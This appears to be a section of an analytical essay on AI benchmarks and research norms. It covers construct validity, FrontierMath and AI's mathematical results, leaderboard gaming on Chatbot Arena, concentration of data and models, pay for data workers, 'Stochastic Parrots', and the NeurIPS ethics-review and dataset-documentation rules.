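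This is good evidence that even a haphazard set of tasks can reveal something broad about a model, which weakens the argument that scores are useful only if the tasks come from a theory of intelligence. But it also raises doubts about whether individual tests measure what their names suggest. If scores on other subjects can largely predict a score on a "reasoning" benchmark, the benchmark may not measure reasoning in particular. Newer models also tend to be better at almost everything, so some of the correlation may reflect general progress in the field.

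Safety tests have the same problem with discriminant validity. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study which found that many popular safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A company could therefore make its model more capable, get a better safety score and present this as progress on safety, even if serious biases remained. The study's term for this is "safetywashing".

### The test of 2026

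Mathematics has since provided an unusually good check on whether high scores reflect real ability. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers, which the research group Epoch AI compiled with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI presented it as a way to assess AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. Wallach and colleagues cited it as one example of a benchmark that comes with ambitious claims but no full definition of what it measures.

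Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Todd, who writes about the future of AI and was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of 2026. AI also made progress on research, which a benchmark of set questions might not measure. In the same month, it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems for which an American institute offered a million dollars each. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was around 2054. By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

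Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas. Critics of benchmarks also had good reason to expect one, but the gap turned out to be small. FrontierMath scores rose quickly in the months before AI began to solve major open problems, so the benchmark seems to have measured something real about research ability. This evidence covers a single subject over a short period, but it is far better than the evidence for most benchmarks.

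These results weaken the suspicion that high scores mostly come from memorised answers. GPT-4 could recall old programming exercises, but no model can have memorised the solution to an unsolved problem. The results also weaken the broader suggestion that a field competing on arbitrary tests is only getting better at tests. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticises sceptics who demand a dramatic achievement from AI and, once it happens, say that nobody ever doubted it. Anyone who in 2021 would have accepted solving a famous problem as proof of real ability should accept it now.

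Much of the critique still holds, because it never depended on AI being incapable. A model that can prove theorems may still be much less accurate for group B. ImageNet's pictures still come mostly from a few rich countries, and a vague definition of "harmlessness" doesn't become clearer when models improve. People know that AI can do research from its proofs, which mathematicians and computers can check step by step, and not from a score of 94% alone. There is no comparable check for whether a chatbot gives good legal advice or a hiring program treats applicants fairly, so people still have to rely on imperfect tests in those areas.

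The open problems also fit well with Raji and colleagues' advice to test systems on concrete tasks with a clear scope, since proving a particular conjecture is a very concrete task.

### The mathematicians' objection

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that AI companies were harming the subject by using its famous problems as a benchmark. AI had solved one of the biggest of these problems a week before (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). Terence Tao, one of the 25, published the declaration as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), and it had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

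The medallists come from outside the responsible AI community, and they have no doubt that AI can solve major problems. But they say solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. People who solved a famous problem nearly always had to find new ideas to do it. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until they could explain them to students. A solved problem was a reliable sign that mathematicians understood more than before. If an AI company hurriedly announces hundreds of answers, mathematicians may not gain the understanding that used to come with them.

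This is a slightly different complaint about construct validity. Raji and colleagues worried that a high score might not reflect the ability it was supposed to measure. The medallists accept that the ability is real, but say that it used to go together with something more valuable and no longer does. Eriksson and colleagues describe the general pattern as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

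Some mathematicians disagree. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the idea of mathematical understanding has changed many times before. Nguyen mentions the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb, and expects groups of people to work through AI's proofs in much the same way. Nguyen's employer builds such systems, but the historical point is sound. The medallists are warning about what could happen if proofs arrive faster than people can study them, and they give no evidence yet that mathematicians or their students understand less than they did.

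When OpenAI released results on 372 problems, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of them. But *The Mathocalypse* expresses no doubt that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in those papers, they would find many uses for them, some of them practical. Aaronson sees this as another reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well.

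## Who gains from leaderboards and larger models, and who bears the cost?

Even if a leaderboard ranked every model correctly, it would help some people more than others. The company in first place would still attract the most customers, while the people who labelled its training data would earn the same wages. Better tests alone can't answer objections about who profits from the scores and who bears the burdens.

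### From a high score to a research agenda

Critics describe a cycle in which a laboratory with a record score attracts press coverage, users and investors, and uses the money to build a larger model. That model sets the next record, which costs more to beat. Laboratories that can't keep up build on the leaders' models or move to cheaper topics, and eventually the few that can still compete decide what most of the field works on.

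Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture*, looked for signs of this in language technology by tracing the models, datasets and earlier records that 100 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference, depended on. Of these, 87 used a pre-trained model, one already trained on a large body of text, and nearly all such models came from companies. Few universities could afford to train their own. Aitken and colleagues cite an estimate of well over $1.3 million to train a model with 11 billion parameters, a modest size even in 2023. They also cite a count showing that companies' share of large AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

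Most of the key works from 2022 that these papers cited had a company author, compared with 13.3% of all papers that year in the field's main archive. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because the archive includes many minor workshops, and 44 of the 100 EMNLP papers had a company author themselves. Aitken and colleagues say they haven't proved corporate capture. University researchers may be glad to have a company's model for free, but they can't easily study how it acquired its faults if only the company knows what went into it.

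### Whose datasets everyone uses

Datasets are concentrated in a similar way. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning research, to find out which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020. For each task, such as face recognition, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses, then

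G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The result is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and close to 1 if nearly everyone uses the same one. Koch and colleagues multiplied it by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of datasets, to correct for small samples. If researchers use one of a task's four datasets 70 times and the others 10 times each, the corrected figure is 0.60, which was also the median across tasks in 2020. Adjusted for the size and age of each task, concentration had risen by about 0.11 in five years, though by less in language technology.

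Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 dataset uses in the catalogue. Researchers often borrowed data from other tasks, and only about 7.5% of image-generation papers used data made for image generation. In face recognition, companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the sole funders of four of the eight leading datasets.

The leading institutions included universities as well as companies, so these figures don't show that companies controlled the field. Koch and colleagues also point out that when a rich institution pays for a dataset and gives it away, everyone else avoids the expense. The losers are mainly people who make datasets for local or unusual problems. Reviewers recognise famous datasets, so authors have a reason to use them even when an obscure one fits better. Koch and colleagues suspect that this lets a few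 institutions shape the research agenda, but say that proving it was beyond the scope of their study.

### Chatbot Arena

By 2025, the best-known leaderboard for language models had no fixed dataset at all. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023, type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two scores gives the chance that one model beats the other. If model A has a score of a and model B a score of b, then

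P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A lead of 100 points means A should win 64% of the time, while a lead of 10 points means only a little over 51%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that large companies had several advantages, even though voters don't know whose answer they are reading. The team examined records of two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Some companies had entered several unnamed models at once, looked at the scores and published only the model they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same three months. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories.

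Every score includes some luck because it depends on a limited number of votes, so the best of several scores will be too high on average. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the difference was within the margin of error, which is true, but a company that can choose between two scores will still publish the luckier one.

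The size of the advantage is less clear. Singh and colleagues describe a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, but about 50 points from testing 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It put the true gain at around 11 points after 50 tests, falling towards zero as new votes come in. Arena has the better case. The two identical models each had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the highest-scoring of 27 equally good models would on average score about 20 points too high, and later votes would gradually correct the error. But a company that tests 27 different models also learns what kind of answer voters like, and it keeps that knowledge after new votes come in.

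The other advantage is data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data from the site and OpenAI 20.4%. The 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena answered that open models had a 40.9% share, which is close to the 38.6% total for the two open categories.

Arena says it shows the best models more often because this is better for its visitors. That seems reasonable, but it also gives the leading companies the most examples of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues tested how much such examples help by raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions in the same style, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena objects that an AI model judges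 the answers on ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to human voters.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Many of Singh's colleagues worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. Arena says that private testing was always open to every provider and that Cohere had used it more than OpenAI had. Arena also promised to mark retired models and to label scores as provisional if a company had tested more than ten versions. Arena's first response on social media disappointed the software developer Simon Willison, who thought it ignored the main problem, which was that companies could hide their losing entries.

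The AI leaderboard Arena now earns money from companies it ranks. Its paid evaluation service, whose customers include AI laboratories, reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). There is no evidence that paying improves a company's rank. However, the government institute that scored the DARPA contests of the 1980s did not risk losing contestants as customers.

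### Llama 4 and FrontierMath

Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised its second place on the Arena leaderboard. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model in second place was an "experimental" version that wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When Arena adjusted for style, the model fell to fifth. The standard version, which developers could download, later ranked 32nd. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters.

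Neighbouring models often have very close scores, so 30 places may be a smaller difference than it sounds. Meta denied training its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* on leaving the company that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. LeCun was on bad terms with Meta by then, but the company's admission that it had used an experimental version supports part of his claim.

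The problem with FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, was access. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems. A contractor who had worked on the benchmark then published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, which complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email to keep them secret from AI companies.

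Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems. The 50 problems kept back for independent checks weren't ready when OpenAI announced its score.

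Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise not to train on the FrontierMath problems, and staff there denied that the problems had guided the development of o3. But a laboratory can benefit from hard problems without training on them. It can test dozens of small experimental models on them every week and keep whichever methods work best, and OpenAI's competitors couldn't do that with FrontierMath. The mathematicians who wrote the problems also lost the chance to refuse, which some would probably have done had they known they were helping an AI company.

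### Unfair, or oppressive?

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, regard such cases as part of a system of oppression. They use the theory of Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher who argued that oppression doesn't require a tyrant. Ordinary institutions can oppress people by systematically preventing them from developing and using their abilities, even if everyone involved means well. Young described five "faces" of oppression, and Branford and Kraft find four of them in benchmarking:

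- Exploitation is the transfer of one group's work to another group's benefit. Researchers everywhere help to raise scores, but mainly rich companies can turn the improvements into products.
- Marginalisation keeps people out of useful participation. Most popular language benchmarks are in English, so a researcher who improves a model's Swahili gets little recognition.
- Powerlessness means taking part without any say over the rules. Small laboratories may compete but rarely decide what counts as winning, and users have to take the scores on trust.
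- Cultural imperialism turns one group's outlook into the normal one. Many researchers, for example, adopted a single company tool's idea of "toxic" language as their standard.

Branford and Kraft call the system an *avoidable* structural injustice, though they don't claim that anyone designed it to do harm. The term comes from the philosopher Maeve McKeown and describes unjust arrangements that powerful people could change but don't. Leading companies could, for instance, publish all their test results or pay for benchmarks in neglected languages.

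Branford and Kraft admit that the word "oppression" is contentious, and they don't establish that researchers are oppressed. Young was writing about groups such as women, Black Americans and the working class, whose position affects most of their lives. A computer scientist at a small university may lose influence or a grant because of leaderboards, but still has a respected profession. Branford and Kraft acknowledge that such professionals wouldn't count as powerless under Young's definition, and they stretch the definition to include them.

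It is also uncertain whether benchmarking causes small laboratories' disadvantage. Large models would be expensive even without leaderboards, and companies would still build them for paying customers. Branford and Kraft do not show that small laboratories do better in a comparable field without benchmarking. They also write that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and make AI seem too difficult for outsiders. That claim was an overstatement in August 2026, and it looked even less accurate in September, when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem.

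Unfair advantage is well documented. A few companies tested many models privately and published the best result, and one company had the answers to a test that its rivals could not see. "Exploitation" much better describes the treatment of the people who prepare the data.

### The people who prepare the data

Leaderboards and larger models depend on people to write test questions, label images and decide which of two answers is better. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI was paying their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. The labels were for a filter that would protect ChatGPT's users from similar text. Some of the workers said the material had traumatised them.

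Data workers also have little influence on the values they record. Models learn what counts as true or offensive from annotators' labels, but Branford and Kraft cite research showing that strict instructions and close supervision make those labels reflect the client's opinions more than the worker's.

As models have improved, companies have needed more help from experts. Job advertisements for FrontierMath offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, and the pay for the better problems was more than a month's wages at the Kenyan rate. The Next Web reports that Mercor and Handshake, two firms that recruit people to train AI, each had about $1 billion or more in annualised revenue by spring 2026. Those revenue figures show how valuable the work is to AI companies, but not how much of the money reaches the workers.

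### "Stochastic Parrots" five years on

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues made the best-known case against ever larger models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, presented at FAccT in 2021. Gebru lost her job at Google in the dispute over the paper. It predates ChatGPT, and some of its four main objections have held up much better than others.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) begins its criticism of large language models with their energy use. It quotes an estimate that one automated search for a better translation model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. The paper especially emphasizes who would suffer, such as people in the Maldives, who might lose their homes to rising seas although hardly anyone was building language models for them. The emissions estimate was much too high. Later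 in 2021, David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, calculated that the search had emitted about one eighty-eighth as much.

Total energy use has nevertheless grown enormously. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's consumption, and expected this to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI. Each task needs much less energy than it used to, but people run far more tasks. Bender and colleagues chose a poor example, but they were right to expect that energy use would become a serious problem.

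"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that a huge collection of web pages over-represents the people who post most, and that nobody can correct the faults of a dataset too large to describe. Of the paper's objections, this one to undocumented data has held up best. Jesse Dodge and colleagues confirmed part of it in 2021 when they examined C4, a collection of web pages. Google had cleaned C4 by deleting every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. By their estimate, the filter removed 42% of documents in African American English but only about 6% of those in white American English.

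An audit by Abeba Birhane and colleagues compared two versions of LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and found that the rate of hateful text was nearly 12% higher in the larger one. In December 2023, David Thiel of Stanford confirmed that another version contained links to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the collection and published a cleaned version in 2024.

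Withdrawing a dataset often comes too late to stop its use. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes one that its owners took down in June 2019 after a newspaper investigation. Copies and derivatives could still be downloaded, and researchers kept publishing papers based on it. Koch and colleagues found two withdrawn collections among the leading face-recognition datasets. Auditors could at least examine LAION and C4, because both were public. The largest companies publish little about their training data, so they avoid most of this scrutiny, and developers who share theirs get the bad publicity.

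Bender and colleagues also feared that large models would preserve old social values, because retraining them would be too expensive to do often. The Black Lives Matter movement, for example, had changed how people wrote about police killings, but a model trained on earlier text would keep repeating the earlier view. This has been less of a problem than they expected, because companies release new models frequently, let them search the web and use human ratings to adjust their behaviour.

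However, a model's maker holds most of the power to change its values. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate and write answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues later found, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), that such training had moved OpenAI's models towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans. The values were easier to change than Bender and colleagues had thought, but most of the people affected had no part in choosing them.

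The title of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" comes from the paper's last main objection. Bender and colleagues described a language model as a parrot that strings words together according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". They argued that readers supply the meaning themselves and so may trust text that no person wrote.

AI's mathematical proofs are hard to reconcile with this account. In a related 2020 paper, Bender and Alexander Koller treated arithmetic as part of the world outside language. They noted that GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that no pure language model would manage it. That same year, GPT-3, a pure language model, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly. By 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

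The "stochastic parrot" description has failed as a prediction about what language models can do. A defender could reply that today's systems also learn from images and from having their answers checked, so they are no longer the models that the paper described. A defender could also say that a proof is only an arrangement of symbols, but if finding a new proof of a famous conjecture counts as arranging symbols, then saying that a system arranges symbols no longer tells us much about what it can't do. Whether such a system means anything in the way a person does remains an open philosophical question.

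The warning to readers doesn't depend on that prediction. People still tend to trust fluent writing, even when they can't check it. A more capable model will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

### Who gained access

The competition that enriched a few companies has also made AI much cheaper. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a model that scored about 65% on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, cost $20 in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. The Decoder found that Meta's two Llama 4 models cost up to ten times less to use than OpenAI's GPT-4o. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which also gives its models away, scored higher than both Llama 4 models on a combined index of seven tests.

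Universities have benefited too. The 100 papers that Aitken and colleagues examined contained 73 claims to a new record. Purely academic teams made 36 of them and teams with a company author made 33, and each group had written about half of the papers. The academics could compete partly because companies had already paid to train the models they started from. A small laboratory could hardly have done this if every company had kept its models secret, and good work from an unknown team would have been harder to notice without shared benchmarks.

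This is a large benefit, and critics of scale sometimes give it too little weight. It addresses the complaint about exclusion better than the complaint about control. A hospital that rents a model over the internet can lose access when the company raises the price or retires that version. If the hospital downloads a model instead, it can keep it and adapt it to the local language, but it still depends on companies to keep releasing good models for free.

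## Have conference rules and documentation standards changed how researchers work?

Individual researchers can do little about the price of a large model or the wages of data workers. But they review one another's papers, so together they can decide what a paper has to contain. Since 2018, responsible AI researchers have tried to use that power to make their colleagues think about harm. They have also designed standard documents to accompany datasets and models.

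Authors can comply with a disclosure rule without telling readers anything new, although a good paragraph discloses a risk that readers might have missed. Supporters of these rules also wanted researchers to choose different projects or carry them out differently. Most of the available figures measure compliance rather than these changes.

### A small change to peer review

In *It's Time to Do Something*, first published as a blog post in 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that computer scientists saw their own work through "rose-colored glasses". They compared this to medical researchers describing a treatment's benefits and leaving out the side effects. They proposed that peer reviewers require papers and grant proposals to discuss all reasonable consequences, good and bad, with evidence for both. As a first test of what was "reasonable", they suggested that researchers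 address any harm related to their work that the press had widely reported.

Hecht and colleagues expected some papers to do more harm than good. They thought conferences should publish these anyway, but they wanted grant reviewers to be very critical of harmful proposals. They also thought a researcher who kept choosing antisocial projects should have trouble getting a job or a promotion, much like a plagiarist. They hoped that writing about harm would lead people to redesign their systems. For example, the inventor of a platform for online piecework might look for a way to make it useful without very low pay.

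### What authors wrote in 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS required every submission to include a broader impact statement on the work's ethical aspects and future consequences for society, both positive and negative, but it did not adopt career penalties. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that it was not applicable.

Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compared the new NeurIPS rule with the ethics boards that approve medical and psychological studies. Those boards review a study before it begins and look mainly at how it treats its participants. NeurIPS asked authors to consider anyone their work might eventually affect, but only after they had finished it, when it was too late to choose a different project.

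Most authors complied with the requirement to include a broader impact statement. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) cites the organisers' figure that about 9% of submissions had no statement, though every accepted paper needed one in its final version. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the proceedings and counted a statement as an opt-out if its authors essentially declined to discuss broader impacts.

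| Main subject of paper | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

The shortest statements were two words, "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words. Without that one, statements averaged 223 words in papers on language technology and only 166 in papers on computer vision, although computer vision includes face recognition and other surveillance tools.

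Ashurst and colleagues also found that authors preferred to write about benefits. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and words for strengths were about twice as common as words for limitations. Counting words is crude, since "we foresee no negative effects" adds to the negative total, but reading the statements gives a similar impression.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 broader impact statements in random order and sorted their contents into themes such as privacy, bias, labour and the environment. Some authors were specific. One team discussed its method in the context of parole decisions, and another warned that a worker's data-entry mistake could make the algorithm recommend the wrong thing. Others named whole fields, such as crowdsourcing, without explaining how their work would affect them. Some listed only benefits, or wrote that the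 consequences were hard to discuss because they depended on how people used the method.

Authors also tended to describe technical drawbacks, noting that a mathematical guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. One team added that "it is also important for the buyer to beware". These warnings may be useful to an engineer, but they don't identify who would be hurt if the method failed.

Even so, disclosure probably improved. Birhane and colleagues found that 98% of the highly cited earlier papers in their sample mentioned no negative potential, whereas about 90% of authors in 2020 wrote something about consequences. This comparison overstates the improvement, because a 2020 statement could describe only positive consequences.

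### Busywork, guesswork and expertise

Many researchers considered the statements busywork. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year, in which respondents described the statement as a "burden". Most had spent less than two hours on it, which is too little time to consult anyone from another field.

Hecht and colleagues had predicted that some authors would copy stock phrases from one paper to the next, but argued that even this would be better than saying nothing. Their argument is weak because stock phrases can also do harm. Prunkl and colleagues warn that a shallow statement may give readers a false sense of security, or lead researchers to treat ethics as a formality to complete at the end.

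Another complaint was that nobody can predict how people will use an algorithm. Hecht and colleagues answered that authors routinely make such predictions when they promise benefits, and should apply the same standard to harms. They also thought many harms were foreseeable, since it was obvious years in advance that self-driving cars could put drivers out of work. The first argument works well against authors who advertise social benefits, but less well against a theorist who promises none. Authors could also make their papers consistent by deleting the promised benefits instead of adding harms.

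The hardest objection is that computer scientists lack the expertise to assess social consequences. Prunkl and colleagues compare asking them to do so with asking ethicists whether an idea is computationally feasible. They describe a British experiment in which nanoscientists had to submit a list of risks with their grant applications. Very few addressed environmental effects, none addressed future effects on society, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. Some said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who examined larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

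Hecht and colleagues describe how the comedian Kumail Nanjiani visited technology companies and immediately asked about dangers that their engineers had never considered. People without training in sociology can see that a program for generating faces can produce fakes. It is much harder to estimate how many people the fakes will harm, or whether a proposed safeguard will work. So authors can reasonably list the obvious risks themselves, but readers shouldn't treat the list as an assessment of those risks.

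### From thirteen papers to hundreds

Alongside the impact statements, NeurIPS introduced an ethics review in 2020. Technical reviewers could flag a paper, and if it was otherwise strong, the organisers passed it to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. The organisers forwarded 13 of more than 9,400 submissions, then rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, such as rewriting the impact statement or removing a problematic dataset.

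*The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell what criteria had led to the four rejections. According to the post, biased data or a breach of professional ethics might justify rejecting a paper, but there is "a fine line" between that and rejecting one because of its questions or results.

The following year, the organisers expanded the ethics review and recruited 105 reviewers for it. They sent them every flagged paper, even those unlikely to be accepted, because they wanted to educate authors rather than police them. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers. The organisers accepted eight papers on ethical conditions, and all eight eventually got in. They rejected another because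 its authors couldn't realistically fix the problems in time.

Which papers received an ethics review depended heavily on luck. In the 2021 experiment, 882 papers went to two committees. Reviewers for one flagged 23 papers and reviewers for the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, so the flags were not purely random. Late in the process, the organisers searched for keywords and found papers that reviewers had missed, including some on surveillance and others that used withdrawn datasets.

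Ethics reviewers disagreed with one another too. Figures from Bengio and colleagues imply that in about a quarter of cases, one reviewer saw an ethical problem in a paper and the other did not. In another third, neither saw one. Some technical reviewers had apparently flagged papers because they disliked how the authors presented the results.

The review has grown a great deal since then.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged papers | Share flagged | Ethics reviewers |
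|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, main track only | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% | 128 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | 396 |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 |

The 2022 row uses the later count from NeurIPS (2023). The original report, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), puts the number of flagged papers at 500. The 2024 figures come from NeurIPS (2024), and NeurIPS (2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers for 2025.

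In 2023 the ethics chairs were "heartened" that the share of dataset papers flagged by reviewers had fallen from 25% to 11%, which they took as a sign that researchers were treating ethics more seriously. They may be right, but reviewers flag papers so inconsistently that the rate is weak evidence about the papers themselves. The overall rate rose in 2024, which by the chairs' reasoning would mean that researchers had become less careful.

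Ethics review has improved some papers. In 2021 ethics reviewers asked authors for fuller discussions of harm, extra experiments, different datasets or limits on who could use the data. Authors replied to 31% of the reviews, and some made significant changes. These changes affect the research as well as its description, but only in a small number of projects that are already nearly complete. A rejection doesn't necessarily stop a project, since authors can submit the paper elsewhere or post it online.

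The NeurIPS ethics review may have had more influence outside the conference. According to Luccioni and colleagues, Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford began similar reviews and cited it as an impetus. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review comes at a more useful time, because researchers applying for certain grants must complete it before they receive the money. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who helped to run the Stanford review, reported in 2021 that 58% of the participants they surveyed thought it had influenced the design of their project. Participants may have exaggerated because the organisers were asking, but the survey is better evidence of changed research than anything from the impact statements.

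### From a section to a checklist

NeurIPS required the separate impact section for only one year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, by that year's programme chairs (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), explains that authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. The chairs replaced the section with a list of questions about limitations, data, reproducibility and possible harm. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can point to the relevant part of the paper. A "no" is acceptable in some cases, and the chairs told reviewers to reward honesty about a paper's weaknesses.

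Putting the questions in the paper template was sensible because authors see them while they are still writing. But the chairs also stopped exempting the discussion of harm from the page limit. They added a ninth page and encouraged authors to use it to discuss social consequences, but an author worried about reviewers could add another experiment instead. The checklist made compliance easier to verify and probably weakened the incentive to write anything substantial. A checklist also does not necessarily cause the good habits it records, since code sharing was already spreading before NeurIPS began asking about it in 2019.

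### The rules in 2026

The current NeurIPS handbook (2026) still requires the checklist. Authors should consider possible harm, but they don't have to include a section on it. Any discussion of it in the main text counts towards the nine-page limit.

Technical reviewers and the area chairs who supervise them can send a paper to ethics review if they suspect a violation of the conference's code of ethics and want an expert's opinion. They can deal with clear cases themselves. The handbook's example is a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, which reviewers should report directly to the area chair.

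The NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers describes the main reviews as the "sole decision-making process" for acceptance. Ethics reviewers can recommend changes but can't reject papers. Their role is weaker than the one described in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020), which reported that a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers.

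Ethics can still affect whether a paper is accepted. The technical reviewers and the area chair read the ethics reviewers' comments before they decide, and in extreme cases the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, however good the science is. Under the scoring instructions, reviewers should give an ordinary "accept" only if they found no unaddressed ethical considerations, and such considerations are one example of a reason to give the lowest score.

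Most of the code covers what authors should consider or communicate, but a few rules limit the research itself. NeurIPS does not accept work whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Authors should not use surveillance to predict people's race or sexuality. They should not use a dataset that its makers have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise it, and they must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage. The rule on withdrawn datasets is probably the easiest to enforce, since the organisers can search papers for the datasets' names.

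### A stricter rule for datasets

NeurIPS has gone further in the track where researchers submit new datasets. In 2026 the organisers renamed it from "Datasets and Benchmarks" to "Evaluations and Datasets". Like critics of benchmark validity, they argue that what researchers measure, and under which assumptions, often shapes their conclusions as much as the model's design does (NeurIPS, 2026). A paper that introduces a dataset must now explain what claims the data can support and the limits of those claims.

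Since 2025, NeurIPS has also required researchers who submit a dataset to describe it in Croissant, a standard format that software can read. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced that the file must now include "responsible AI" fields, which cover the data's limitations, likely biases and intended uses, among other things. The track's chairs hope that this will prevent misuse and misleading conclusions.

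Reviewers receive an automatic report on whether the fields are present and the links work. Under the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, they then judge whether the authors have documented the data adequately, including any sensitive personal information. If the fields are empty or contain only placeholder text, the organisers may reject the paper without a full review. Authors in the main track can usually answer "no" to a checklist question without this risk.

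This should produce high compliance, and it may improve disclosure because users can find the same information in the same place each time. But software can only check that authors have written something under "biases". A reviewer would have to know the data well to notice what the authors left out.

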